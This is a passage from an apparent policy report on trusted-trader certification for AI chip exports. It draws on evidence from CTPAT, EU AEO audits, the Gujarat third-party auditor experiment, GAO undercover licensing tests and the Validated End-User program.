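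Martonosi and Barnett (2006) replied in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?* that terrorist groups have limited members, and that attackers who learn that they face a thorough search may give up. Both replies are weaker for chips. A company is easier to replace than a recruit. If each new company had an independent 80 percent chance of rejection (again an illustration), someone who set up five would have about a 67 percent chance of getting at least one certified. Ownership checks could help by linking the applications. A diverter that fails vetting can also apply for an ordinary license or buy from a reseller instead of giving up.

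Martonosi and Barnett also offer a formula that helps with designing a program. The chance of stopping an attacker is roughly

p + C × e,

where p is the detection rate of the basic check that everyone gets, C is the chance that officials have classed the attacker as high-risk, and e is the extra detection that a thorough check adds. Because C and e are both below 1, a small improvement in p does more good than an equal improvement in either of the others. For chips, this favors a basic check after delivery that no firm can earn its way out of.

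### Where the freed inspectors go

Defenders of trusted programs reply that inspectors who spend less time on trusted firms can spend more on everyone else. Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette (2011) modeled this for airports in *Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program*, assuming that each increase in screening effort raises detection by less than the one before. In one example, screeners detect 60 percent of attackers when they treat everyone alike. If half the travelers become trusted and screeners shift half the effort spent on them to the other line, detection falls to about 37 percent in the trusted line and rises to about 75 percent in the other.

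The table extends this example with the 80 percent rejection rate used earlier, so a fifth of attackers obtain trusted status. The numbers are illustrative.

| Program | Detection, trusted line | Detection, other line | Detection overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60% | 60% |
| Half of travelers join, savings go to the other line | 37% | 75% | 67% |
| Half join, government keeps the savings | 37% | 60% | 55% |
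| One in ten joins, savings go to the other line | 37% | 62% | 57% |

If half of travelers are in the program, overall detection improves as long as fewer than about 39 percent of attackers get into it. The limit is about 8 percent if only a tenth of travelers are enrolled. RAND's *Costs, Benefits, and Efficiency of Aviation Security Measures* (2012) also gives the conditions that the savings must go to screening everybody else and that participation must be high.

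Chip exports could meet the participation condition if it is measured by volume, since a few large distributors dominate. The savings condition is harder to meet. CTPAT frees CBP officers from opening containers at American ports, but those officers do not inspect data centers in Malaysia. BIS makes so few end-use checks that skipping trusted firms would free few visits for other firms. Certification would save more time on license reviews, but the government would have to redirect that saving to overseas inspections.

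Even when the conditions hold, the security gain may be small. Schneier's *Security Analysis of TSA PreCheck* (2016) reports on a study of the US program that gives vetted air travelers lighter screening. The program improved risk reduction by perhaps up to 1 percent under most realistic assumptions, and worsened risk reduction by about 0.1 percent under the worst assumptions. Shorter lines were a much larger benefit.

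### What the models leave open

These formulas can't be applied to chips with much confidence because nobody knows what share of applicants are diverters or how often vetting would reject them. Criminal cases cover only the diverters who were caught. Bakshi and Gans had the same problem with CTPAT. Although the program was already several years old, they could not meaningfully compare its actual membership with the membership their model predicted.

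The models also assume that the certified firm commits the violation and bears the penalty or, in the case of CTPAT, that the violator is an outsider. Chip diversion often fits neither case. In the Malaysian example, an honest certified distributor may sell a server to a reseller that then diverts it. Threatening the distributor's status would not deter the reseller unless the distributor were responsible for what its customers do. A government could make it responsible and revoke its status whenever chips went missing downstream. The distributor would then have a strong reason to vet its resellers, but an equally strong reason not to report a diversion it discovered.

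## Experiments and undercover tests of vetting and auditing

Bakshi and Gans assumed that a private auditor, paid by the firms it audits, always notices when one of them shirks. Researchers in India have measured how often such auditors report the truth. Others have tested vetting by posing as customers or license applicants. None of these tests involved AI chips, but in each one the testers knew the right answer and could compare it with what the checkers did.

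### Auditors whom the audited firm pays

Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to commission a yearly audit from a private firm. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's water and smoke, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator recertifies audit teams every two years, no firm may audit the same plant more than three years running, and an auditor that files false reports can lose its certification. But each plant chooses and pays its own auditor.

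Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 of these plants with the regulator's cooperation. They left 240 under the existing system. To find the true pollution levels, they sent staff from engineering colleges on unannounced visits to repeat a sample of the auditors' measurements.

Under the existing system, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. For particles in smoke, auditors reported 7 percent of readings above the limit, but 59 percent of the repeat readings were above it. The auditors' particle readings also clustered suspiciously, with about 73 percent in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with 19 percent of the repeat readings.

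Many auditors probably never took the measurements. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200. Plants reported an average price of about $480, while an honest audit of a textile plant cost about $800.

Critics argue that paid audits protect the audited firm, and in Gujarat they did. A plant with a false report had met its legal duty and had a document recording it as clean. The regulator distrusted the reports so much that it barely reviewed them. A chip regulator that trusted such reports could be worse off than one with no audits, because it would skip visits it might otherwise make.

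Credit ratings show a similar pattern. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. This evidence is observational, so companies that bring in more business may differ in other ways. Bazerman and his coauthors go further and argue that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If that were the whole problem, changing how auditors are hired and paid would not help much.

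### Taking the choice away from the plant

For the other 233 plants, the researchers made four changes as a single package:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund.
- The engineering colleges rechecked a random 20 percent of readings, and auditors knew that this could happen.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

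Auditors became 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one. This suggests that auditors' bias depends heavily on how they are hired and paid, since the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms.

By a rough estimate from the published averages, auditors reported about a third of violations under the old system and about 86 percent under the new one. Under the old system, about 44 percent of readings were truly over the limit, but auditors reported about 16 percent as over it.

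In the example where Bakshi and Gans's formula required CBP to audit half its members each year, auditors as unreliable as Gujarat's were at first would raise the requirement to about 1.4 audits per member per year. With auditors as reliable as Gujarat's were after the reform, CBP would need to audit about 58 percent of members a year.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 percent according to J-PAL's case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. J-PAL is a research network that includes some of the experiment's authors. The share of readings within the legal limit rose only from about 57 to 60 percent, an increase that could be due to chance.

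The regulator's penalties probably explain the gap. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The dirtiest plants cleaned up, while the mild violators mostly kept polluting. Better chip audits would likewise deter only the diversions that BIS was willing to punish.

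The reform also did not make more plants submit reports. About 30 percent filed none in a given year, and there were signs that very dirty plants were especially likely not to file. In a chip program, officials would have to treat a missing audit as a failed one.

Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015, using software to choose the auditors so that officials have no say. India's 2025 national audit rules also use random selection, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But the experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect could fade if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with auditors.

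### What a chip audit could copy

Random assignment of auditors is the easiest change to copy. If BIS accredited private export auditors to check chips after delivery, as one proposal suggests, it could choose the auditor for each data center at random, but it would need several qualified firms in each country. Gujarat had 34 to 42 audit firms in the study areas, while a country with two accredited chip auditors would gain little from random assignment. BIS could also pay auditors a flat fee, funded by a levy on exporters, so that no auditor depended on a particular client.

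Rechecks would be easier to score for chips than for pollution. Pollution varies from day to day, so an honest auditor and an honest rechecker can get different results, but they should find the same serial numbers unless someone has moved the chips. Finding people to do the second visits would be difficult. If auditors visited 1,000 data centers a year, rechecking a fifth of them would take 200 visits, equal to about 11 percent of all the end-use checks that BIS completed in fiscal year 2025.

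Accuracy bonuses would probably help less. In Gujarat, pay for the best and worst auditors differed by about $350 per audit, and a diverter who stood to gain $50 million could easily offer an auditor more than that. The main deterrent would have to be the fear of losing accreditation, which again depends on rechecks.

The experiment cannot show which of the changes mattered, so copying only one would be risky. Auditors reported sharply higher pollution as soon as the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had a separate effect, but the researchers did not randomize that change. They doubt that higher pay alone would have worked, since auditors could simply have kept the money. They cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

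All four changes give auditors a stronger incentive to report what they can see. A chip auditor can see racks and serial numbers, so the reforms would help confirm the chips' end location but do much less to verify their end use.

### Who asks a customer for identification

Vetting also depends on whether sellers ask customers who they are. International rules require the agents who set up companies to do this, so that police can trace a company to its real owner. The rules matter for chips because a diverter may order through a shell company.

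In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers to test whether agents follow the rules. In the first round, around 2010 and 2011, they sent 7,146 emails to 3,773 agents in more than 170 jurisdictions. In each email, a fictitious consultant asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the agent needed. They varied the customer at random, from low-risk consultants to people who resembled money launderers, corrupt officials or terrorist financiers.

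EGAP's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, a brief from a network of researchers who run field experiments, reports that about 60 percent of the emails got no reply. Of the agents who replied, 22 percent asked for no identification, and about 26 percent asked for some but not for a properly certified copy. In total, 48 percent fell short of the standard.

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares two rounds of the experiment and reports that agents in offshore centers did best. The last column of the table is the inverse of the one before it.

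| Agents' location | Agents in the sample | Emails needed to get one offer without identification | Share of emails that got such an offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore financial centers | 505 | More than 25 | Under 4% |
| Developing countries | 1,039 | 12 | About 8% |
| OECD (mostly rich) countries | 2,229 | About 10 | About 10% |

American agents ignored 78 percent of the emails. But of their 660 replies, 274 offered a company without asking for identification, only 62 asked for it, and 324 were refusals.

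Agents' refusal and compliance rates were about the same for suspicious customers as for ordinary ones. This is a problem for trusted-trader programs, which depend on telling high-risk firms from low-risk ones. However, the agents were not trained customs officers, and the researchers tested what the agents asked for by email, not whether they would have formed the company.

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade in which many governments tightened their ownership rules. The share of emails that brought an offer without identification rose from 8.7 to 10 percent, and the share that brought a fully compliant reply fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. The sample of agents had changed, so the decline in compliance may not be real, but there was no sign of improvement.

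One reason may be that the new public registers of company owners often rely on what the owner declares. The British register, for example, has listed a Mr Jesus Christ living in "Heaven". CBP's new rule for importers is stronger on this point because it requires brokers to examine corporate documents, though forged or misleading documents could still pass.

Findley and colleagues also compared agents' behavior in 2010 with the strictness of each country's laws. The laws account for only 17 percent of the variation in behavior, though the researchers call the relationship relatively strong. The United States was by far the most important outlier among the major jurisdictions. Outside pressure may matter more. Rich countries pushed offshore centers hard to tighten their rules, which is probably why those centers did better than the rich countries did. Similar pressure might also work on the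 places where chip resellers cluster.

Company agents sell shell companies for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars each, so they have little reason to spend a day vetting one customer. A distributor selling a large order of AI servers can afford to investigate the buyer, but the size of the sale also gives it more reason to ignore warning signs.

### Fictitious firms and radioactive materials

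GAO investigators have repeatedly tested the licensing system for radioactive materials, a system with a task similar to that of BIS. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and state agencies must license the hospitals and engineering firms that need these materials without licensing someone who wants to build a dirty bomb.

In 2007, GAO investigators set up two fake businesses, obtained a genuine license and altered it, according to Woodward (2017) in *Discussion of GAO Report on NRC's Materials Licensing Program*. Sellers then agreed to supply devices that together held a dangerous quantity of radioactive material.

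The NRC suspended part of its licensing when it learned of the test, according to World Nuclear News' *Lapses exposed at the NRC*. It then announced that it would visit every new applicant for these materials or require them to come in and prove their good faith. In the same statement (NRC, 2007), the agency played down the danger and compared the radiation from such a bomb to that from a CT scan of the chest and stomach.

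An independent panel later explained that the application had been so convincing because the NRC had published its procedure, so the investigators knew every check in advance, according to Government Executive's *Independent panel recommends tighter access to radioactive materials* (2008). The panel advised the NRC to remove details that could help a malicious applicant. Customs authorities must also decide how much detail to publish, since honest firms need to read the certification criteria and smugglers can read them too.

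GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes how investigators tried again with three fictitious companies. They leased empty premises for each and did not try to make them look like working businesses. Officials visited all three, and their hard questions on two of the visits led to refusals. On the other visit, the official accepted the investigators' assurances and the company got its license. Sellers then again committed to supply a dangerous quantity.

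A site visit therefore helps only if the visitor is skeptical. But three attempts are too few to give a useful success rate. With one license obtained, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 91 percent.

The NRC responded by sending letters to the 37 states that issue licenses, holding training sessions on how to carry out the visits, and setting up two working groups. In 2019 it also updated its guidance to require in-person visits to all unknown applicants, including questions about security.

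In a further test, described in GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), both sellers that investigators approached with forged licenses still sold them radioactive material. The investigators refused delivery. GAO urged the NRC to make sellers confirm licenses of this kind with the authority that issues them. The NRC drafted a rule, but its commissioners split two to two on it in March 2024, and two years later the NRC had taken no further action.

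For chips, a cheap remedy would be for sellers to check any certificate they are shown with the customs authority that issued it. American and EU customs authorities already share members' status with each other, and a government could let sellers look it up too.

### Buying controlled goods

The test closest to export compliance appears in GAO's *Military And Dual-Use Technology* (2009). Investigators posing as an American company sought 12 kinds of controlled goods from sellers in the United States, including night-vision equipment and switches that can detonate nuclear weapons. They bought ten, borrowed one for free and got a written quote for the last, which was too expensive to buy. Seven of the 12 had already been involved in criminal export cases, according to the Arms Control Association's *GAO Finds Gap in U.S. Export Controls*.

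The sellers had broken no law, because the rules covered exports and required checks on domestic buyers only if the seller had reason to suspect an export. Several had set up their own checks anyway, but none exposed the deception. Some asked the buyer to sign a form stating the end use, and the investigators signed it falsely. Another seller searched public records for the fictitious buyer and saw nothing suspicious. One manufacturer had trained its staff extensively in export rules, but the training was of little use because staff did not have to verify the buyer's answers.

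One seller went further and certified the bogus company as a distributor. The seller normally sold night-vision devices only to the military and the police, but it exempted distributors from this restriction, so the company could have bought a substantial number. This is the closest parallel to trusted-trader status in these tests, because the seller granted distributor status without adequate vetting, and that status removed the check that might have caught the buyer.

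The investigators also mailed dummy versions of several items to a country known as a transshipment point, and US customs did not inspect the packages. Officials at the Commerce and State Departments and the enforcement agencies were not surprised, and told GAO that they had no practical way to find controlled goods in ordinary-looking packages. The State Department pointed to its work educating sellers. GAO concluded that the government had to stop such purchases at the point of sale.

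The test led to few immediate changes. One manufacturer cut off a distributor that had failed to ask for military identification, and another seller promised to consider new controls for online orders. Sellers of AI chips now have more guidance than these sellers did, because BIS listed red flags for them in 2025. But most of those red flags still help only if the seller notices that an answer is false.

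### When the buyer has a government behind it

A state-backed buyer can prepare far better than any of these testers did. GAO's investigators left their offices empty, and the fictitious consultants sent short emails. A government could give a front company real staff and accounts and several years of honest trade. The cases where vetting failed are therefore better evidence about chips than the cases where it worked. A check that missed an empty office would probably not stop a state, and the visits that exposed two empty offices might miss a working one.

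A terrorist needs only one purchase, but a buyer who wants enough chips for a large AI cluster may have to deceive sellers many times, and each attempt could fail. Certification makes repeated deception easier, because a front company that passes once gets lighter checks on every later shipment. Officials could reduce this risk by vetting a certified firm again whenever its orders grow sharply.

The Gujarat results apply best where auditors face only financial pressure. The plants there were small or medium-sized and could influence an auditor mainly by hiring or firing it, so random assignment and central pay removed most of their power over auditors. A government can also threaten an auditor's staff or withdraw its permission to work. An auditor checking H200 chips inside China would need the Chinese government's consent to operate, and so would any replacement BIS chose at random.

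## What auditors and seizure records show about customs programs

Auditors can examine a whole program for years using the files of real members, while undercover tests show only how officials treat an invented firm on a single day. GAO has reviewed CTPAT repeatedly since 2003, and the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, published its first audit of the AEO program in 2023. These reviews cover cargo security and customs duty and do not count diverted chips, but they show whether officials carry out the required checks and what happens when a certified firm gets into trouble.

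### Early reviews of CTPAT

In CTPAT's first years, importers could get lighter inspections before CBP had validated their security. GAO's 2005 review said in its title that CBP was reducing scrutiny with "Limited Assurance of Improved Security". In response, CBP wrote minimum security criteria for each type of member and made importers' benefits depend on validation. By GAO's 2008 review, CBP had validated 79 percent of its 7,948 certified companies. For the other 1,700 or so, it still had only their customs history and what they had written about themselves.

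For its 2008 review, GAO also examined 25 completed validations and interviewed 11 specialists. It did not sample randomly, so it could describe problems but not measure how common they were. Specialists recorded their findings on an electronic form that entered "no" wherever they left a question blank, so a supervisor could not tell a failed criterion from an unanswered question. CBP also measured how smoothly trade flowed but not whether members' supply chains had become more secure.

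By the time of the 2017 review, CBP had moved its records to a new system that altered some members' certification dates, so staff had to check the dates by hand. GAO found that specialists still completed the required validations because each field office kept its own list. But the figures CBP had used since 2012 to compare inspections of members and nonmembers were unreliable, and CBP could not be sure that members had received the benefits it advertised.

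CBP fixed most of what GAO listed. It gave the field offices a common worksheet in 2017, and in March 2019 it finished correcting accounts that showed the wrong membership status. Measuring security took much longer. GAO asked for such measures in 2005 and 2008, and had to ask again in 2026.

### Five years of incidents

GAO's January 2026 review covers fiscal years 2020 to 2024 and combines two sets of records. One is CBP's seizure database, which contains about 215,000 security incidents in the cargo supply chain. The other is a spreadsheet at CTPAT headquarters, where staff look through the previous 24 hours of seizures each day and type in any that involve a member.

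The spreadsheet contained about 2,200 incidents involving 480 program members. Those incidents were about 1 percent of the total. The 480 were about 4 percent of the program's almost 11,000 members, though they accumulated over five years and the membership total is from August 2025. Nearly half the members' incidents involved drugs. About 5 percent involved people entering the country without inspection, such as stowaways on trains.

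Two-thirds of the 480 members with incidents had only one each, so the other 160 were involved in at least 85 percent of the total. Most incidents involved at least one of 31 air carriers and 34 sea carriers. These companies carry other people's cargo, and smugglers may have used them without their knowledge. Only 49 of the program's roughly 3,300 importers were involved in any incidents.

Only one certified exporter appears, with two incidents. This is weak evidence that exporters are safe, because CTPAT was designed mainly for goods entering the United States.

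### What the 1 percent figure can mean

CT Strategies, a consultancy that writes for CTPAT members, takes the figure as support for treating members as lower-risk. There is a good case for this reading, because members bring in over half of US imports by value but account for 1 percent of the incidents. Their incident rate per dollar is therefore about 100 times lower than everyone else's.

Much of that gap comes from how CBP counts incidents. Express carriers, which deliver parcels door to door, account for 81 percent of all incidents in the seizure database. A parcel of counterfeit watches has little in common with a container of machinery, so leaving out express parcels gives a fairer comparison. Members' share then rises to about 5 percent, assuming that few of their own incidents involved express parcels.

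The spreadsheet also left out most counterfeits for four of the five years. Counterfeits are the largest category in the seizure database, at 39 percent, but headquarters staff logged two intellectual-property incidents involving members in the first four years and then 374 in fiscal year 2024. CBP officials said the program had begun to record small trademark violations and the chemicals used to make fentanyl. Members' total recorded incidents quadrupled that year, probably in large part because staff were recording more kinds of seizure, so the 2024 figures may be a better guide than the earlier ones.

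| Basis of comparison | Members' incidents | All incidents | Members' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents, 2020–2024 | about 2,200 | 214,941 | 1.0% |
| Without express carriers, 2020–2024 | about 2,200 | 40,969 | 5.4% |
| Drugs only, 2020–2024 | 1,122 | 63,372 | 1.8% |
| All incidents, 2024 | up to 1,043 | 45,227 | 2.3% |
| Without express carriers, 2024 | up to 1,043 | 11,953 | 8.7% |

The shares are calculated from GAO's counts, and the two sets of records don't match exactly. The spreadsheet omits incidents that field offices discovered or that members reported themselves. CTPAT's acting director believed that self-reports were rare, but no one at CBP could give GAO a number. The spreadsheet also overcounts some seizures, because staff sometimes logged the same one once for each member involved.

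Members' share of incidents also varies by type of transport. The seizure database has 323 incidents on trains, while the spreadsheet has 208 involving certified rail carriers. Presumably most of the railroads that cross the border are members, so they account for most of the incidents on trains. An average across all types of transport is therefore a poor guide to how a certified firm compares with its uncertified competitors.

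Inspection rates are a further difficulty. CBP inspects members' cargo less, so it finds less there. Suppose that members' cargo contains contraband at a rate c₁ per dollar and CBP inspects it at a rate i₁, and that c₂ and i₂ are the same rates for everyone else. Members' recorded incidents per dollar, relative to everyone else's, are then

(c₁ × i₁) / (c₂ × i₂).

Excluding express carriers, this ratio is about 1 to 18. Members would be as risky as everyone else only if CBP inspected their cargo 18 times less often. If CBP inspected it five times less often, members would still be three to four times as safe. On the 2024 figures, they would be about twice as safe.

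GAO's 2026 review does not give the inspection rates, so these figures are illustrations. The formula treats inspections as random, although CBP targets suspicious cargo, and it counts dollars instead of shipments. Expensive goods travel in fewer containers per dollar, so the formula makes the holders of expensive cargo look safer than they are.

CTPAT members are probably less risky than the average importer, though by a much smaller margin than the headline figure suggests. This does not show that the program made them safer, because companies with good security find it cheaper to join, and GAO did not compare the same firms before and after they joined. The distinction hardly matters for sorting cargo, since a certificate can be a useful signal even if it changes nobody's behavior, but it matters a great deal to a government that hopes certification will make chip resellers more careful.

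A clean record is also weak evidence about a single small firm. More than 88,500 truck, rail and sea containers entered the United States each day in fiscal year 2024, according to GAO's review of CBP's partnerships with private companies. The seizure database lists about 3,000 incidents that year on commercial ships, commercial trucks and trains, or one for roughly every 11,000 containers. An importer of average risk bringing in 100 containers a year would expect one recorded incident a century. AEO programs ask applicants for a clean record, and a small reseller would nearly always have one.

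### What CBP did about the incidents

CBP's guidance required a post-incident analysis whenever a member was involved in a security incident, to establish who was at fault and whether to suspend or remove the member. GAO found that specialists had completed this analysis for 35 of about 2,200 incidents over five years, or less than 2 percent. Officials said that staff did one only when the program's leaders asked for it, and that the guidance was out of date.

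CBP's records show that it suspended or removed 166 of the 480 members, or 35 percent. But GAO found 30 apparent duplicates among the 166 records and seven cases where a record was missing, and it judged the data too unreliable for its original purpose. If each duplicate is one surplus record, the count falls to about 136 members, or 28 percent. Some of the members that CBP did not suspend or remove may have deserved no penalty, and CBP officials said they try to work with a member on its weaknesses before acting against it.

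These records suggest that members kept their status about two-thirds of the time even after CBP had caught their cargo. A dishonest firm could therefore discount V, the value of that status in the deterrence formula used earlier, by about two-thirds.

In September 2021, officers seized prescription medication carried by an airline in CTPAT. CTPAT staff noted that they would not analyze the incident and gave no reason. The airline was involved in 37 more incidents before CBP suspended it in October 2023, and in three more during the suspension. CBP reinstated it in April 2024, and another incident occurred that day. The airline had 76 incidents between its reinstatement and the end of September, and GAO found no sign of further action that fiscal year.

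Part of that last jump may come from the wider logging that began around then, and the airline may have been a victim of its customers. The case comes from a random sample of only five members, so it can't show how common such histories are. It is useful because CBP recorded no reason for leaving the airline alone in 2021, so a later official could not tell whether that was a considered decision or an oversight.

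CBP can act quickly when a case is large enough. In 2019, officers examining seven containers on the cargo ship MSC Gayane in Philadelphia noticed anomalies, and the authorities seized over 17 tons of cocaine, according to ICE, the US immigration and customs enforcement agency. FreightWaves' *MSC loses preferred customs status over cocaine bust on ship (with video)* reported that the ship's operator, MSC, lost its CTPAT status within days. CBP restored the status after it had completed its investigation and prosecutors had charged a crew member, according to Panjiva's *MSC Suffers Cocaine Hangover as Handling Falls, Status Reinstated*.

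MSC's suspension offers a rare hint of how much trusted-trader status matters to a carrier's business. Its US-bound volume in August fell 5.6 percent from a year earlier, compared with a 0.7 percent drop for all shipping lines, and its shipments from Central and South America fell 38.6 percent. Panjiva links the decline to the suspension, but customers may also have left because of the cocaine itself.

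GAO attributes the weak follow-up mostly to administrative problems. Staff typed records by hand, and 39 percent of incident spreadsheet entries lacked a description of the goods seized. Officials did not know that the law required a yearly plan matching staff to the program's whole workload. They had also not estimated how much work incidents would create, partly because they did not expect members to be involved in any. An agency may find it hard to plan for misconduct by firms it has certified.

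CBP has since changed its procedures, and by May 2026 GAO had closed all six of its recommendations as implemented. CBP now checks a random sample of incident records every quarter, including reports from field offices and members. It has written criteria for suspending and removing members, with a table that matches types of incident to penalties. It also has a work plan for fiscal year 2027 and a five-year strategy with measurable goals, its first published strategy for the program since 2004. GAO based these decisions on documents CBP supplied and statements from officials. The changes should be judged by whether CBP investigates more than 2 percent of incidents, but the records needed to check that do not exist yet.

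### The European record

AEO status is far more common in European trade than CTPAT membership is in American trade. The EU had 18,210 certified firms at the end of 2022, and such firms took part in 74 percent of its imports and 83 percent of its exports in 2020, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Operadores económicos autorizados* (2023). Coverage that wide lets customs officers concentrate on the remaining trade, but it also means that AEO status cannot identify a small group of exceptionally reliable firms.

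The auditors visited Bulgaria, Denmark, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain, and received 3,259 replies to a survey of AEOs across the EU. They examined five applications in each country, found no major problems, and concluded that the program strengthens supply-chain security. They also stated that AEOs commit markedly fewer breaches than other traders, but gave no figure.

When the auditors asked the European Commission how many authorizations countries had suspended or revoked, it could not give accurate numbers. National authorities report on the program voluntarily, and no indicator had data from every member state. The audit therefore provides no European counterpart to CTPAT's 166 suspensions and removals. In its reply, *The Authorised Economic Operators* (2023), the Commission said that it knew of the problem and had been checking data quality since 2021, but that recording these decisions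 was up to the member states.

Several of the audit's findings would matter for chips:

- A country handling an application must sometimes ask others whether the firm has broken their rules. If a consulted authority does not answer within 80 days, the law treats the firm as having passed. Authorities in 15 countries left 94 of 1,071 such requests unanswered.
- When a firm's branch in another country broke customs or tax rules, the authorities there did not tell the country that had certified the firm. A distributor could keep its status at home while its branch abroad misbehaved.
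- Officers visited certified firms at least every three years to check security, but not all monitoring plans included the firm's commercial and transport records. Those are the records that would name the buyer of a server.
- New rules required countries to reassess all 14,707 existing authorizations by May 2019, but they recorded only 13,003 reassessments. One of the five countries had fully reassessed 40 percent of its firms and only partly reassessed the rest.

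Countries also disagreed about what counts as a serious breach. Bulgaria judged by the size of the fine, and the Netherlands by the prison sentence the offense could carry. Denmark, Ireland and Spain decided case by case. Ireland broadly did well in the audit, according to The Irish Times' *Trusted traders scheme need more clarity, European auditors warn* (2023), so the lack of a definition need not mean lax officials. But a firm that one country would refuse could get the status in another, and every EU country would then have to recognize it.

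The auditors tested compliance directly by checking 30 import declarations by AEOs in each country, deliberately choosing risky ones. In three of the countries, customs systems had wrongly accepted 7 of the 90 declarations, for example where a firm had declared a commercial shipment of alcohol or tobacco as a private or low-value one. The firms had still paid the right duty. Because the sample was chosen for risk, this 8 percent is not an estimate of the general error rate. The cases do show that a certified firm's false description can get past an automated check, and an AI server declared as ordinary computer equipment might get through the same way.

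In the survey, 60 percent of firms had noticed fewer inspections since they became AEOs, and 35 percent said they got priority when officers selected their goods for inspection. Outside the Netherlands, customs systems in the countries visited did not automatically recognize firms certified elsewhere. A chip program that promised faster clearance across borders would face the same problem, and firms that get no benefit have little reason to guard their status.

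Customs programs also rely on foreign governments to vet firms. The EU has recognized China's certified traders since 2014, so a firm that Chinese customs officers approve can get lighter treatment in Europe. The auditors found that the Commission did not regularly check whether its partners had changed their programs. CTPAT has 19 recognition arrangements with foreign governments, covering 45 countries. These countries include Taiwan and Singapore but not Malaysia, so in the example of the Malaysian data center, customs officers there would not recognize CBP's certificate when the server arrived.

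According to a draft European Parliament report, the Commission conceded in its proposal for the new customs code that national practices diverged and that monitoring AEOs was difficult. The new code's more regular checks are too recent to have a track record.

### Goods that pass customs lawfully

Drugs, counterfeits and stowaways are already violations when they reach the border, so an officer who opens the right container can see them. Chip diversion usually begins after lawful delivery, and CBP's database covers only incidents that end in a seizure. A reseller that diverted every server it bought could therefore be among the 96 percent of CTPAT members with no recorded incident.

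For this reason, even a perfect version of the 1 percent figure would provide almost no information about chip diversion. It would help only with the minority of cases in which someone smuggles chips through customs under a false description, because inspectors could in principle find those chips.

Europe has closer evidence, though from a scheme that is not specific to AEOs. Importers can bring goods into the EU free of value-added tax if they send them on to another member state. Like the conditions on a chip license, this one applies after customs has released the goods. In 2025 the European Court of Auditors found no guarantee that the goods were being sent on, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe*, and it identified significant tax losses in the imports it sampled. Wahl (2025), in *ECA*, reports that the auditors found serious shortcomings in national checks and gaps in the law.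 Tax authorities often did not know where the goods had gone, even though they lose money directly when the scheme fails and so have more reason than most to follow them.

The findings about administration apply to a chip program better than the incident rates do. CBP had physical evidence and a member to question for every incident in its spreadsheet, yet it completed a formal analysis for fewer than one in fifty. BIS would often have neither the goods nor a reseller within reach of American law. It would need better records than CBP kept, because a missing description or a misspelled location could hide the shipment an investigator was looking for.

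BIS could also avoid repeating the confusion over the 1 percent figure. If it visited certified chip buyers less often than others, it would find less diversion among them even if they were no more honest. Choosing some end-use checks at random, at the same rate for both groups, would allow a fair comparison. By the earlier sampling formula, about 300 random checks that found no diversion would show with 95 percent confidence that the rate was below 1 percent, provided inspectors recognized diversion when they saw it. Three hundred checks in each group would equal about a third of the 1,840 that BIS completed in fiscal year 2025.

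## The record of programs that certify the end user

Since June 2007, BIS has had a program called Validated End-User (VEU) authorization that certifies the firms receiving goods, whereas customs certification concerns the firms shipping them. Exporters can send listed goods to a VEU firm without applying for a license each time. In return, the firm accepts limits on how it uses the goods, keeps records and agrees to let American officials visit. VEU therefore covers the period after delivery, which AEO status and CTPAT mostly leave out.

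### A status for the buyer

In a 2008 review, GAO compared VEU with the two kinds of license then available, both of which went to the exporter. An individual license covered particular goods for one recipient and generally lasted two years. A special comprehensive license, a kind of trusted-exporter status, covered many shipments over four years if both the exporter and its customer ran internal control programs. VEU status belongs to the buyer and lasts until the government revokes it.

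An applicant names the goods it wants and the sites where it will receive them. Officials at the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, then check the firm's ownership and licensing history, any enforcement record, whether the goods suit its business, and what the intelligence agencies know about it. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State must vote unanimously to approve the firm, but can revoke its status by majority vote.

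Approved firms in China had to certify that they would use the goods only for civilian purposes at approved sites. Commerce could add conditions, such as customer screening or a limit on how advanced a chip a factory could make with American machines. No AEO program described earlier lets customs officers set such conditions for goods they have already released.

Commerce reviewed each firm every six months, using public data, intelligence and the firm's own reports. It planned to add export records once shipments began. After a review, the committee could order a site visit, which was meant to be broader than an ordinary end-use check of one licensed shipment.

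### Five trusted firms

In October 2007, Commerce approved its first five firms in China. Three could receive equipment or materials for making chips: Applied Materials China, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) and Shanghai Hua Hong NEC. The other two were National Semiconductor and BHA Aerocomposite Parts, which made aircraft parts. Together the five accounted for 18 percent of the value of licensed exports to China in 2006.

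Three months later, the Wisconsin Project, a research group that works against the spread of nuclear weapons, argued in *In China We Trust?* (2008) that two of the five should have failed the vetting. It traced Hua Hong NEC through a chain of companies to a state-owned conglomerate that made military electronics. The State Department had sanctioned another of the conglomerate's subsidiaries in 2006 over dealings with Iran or Syria. BHA's owners included a state company that built fighters and bombers. BHA's American co-owners, Boeing and Hexcel, had both paid fines over alleged export violations.

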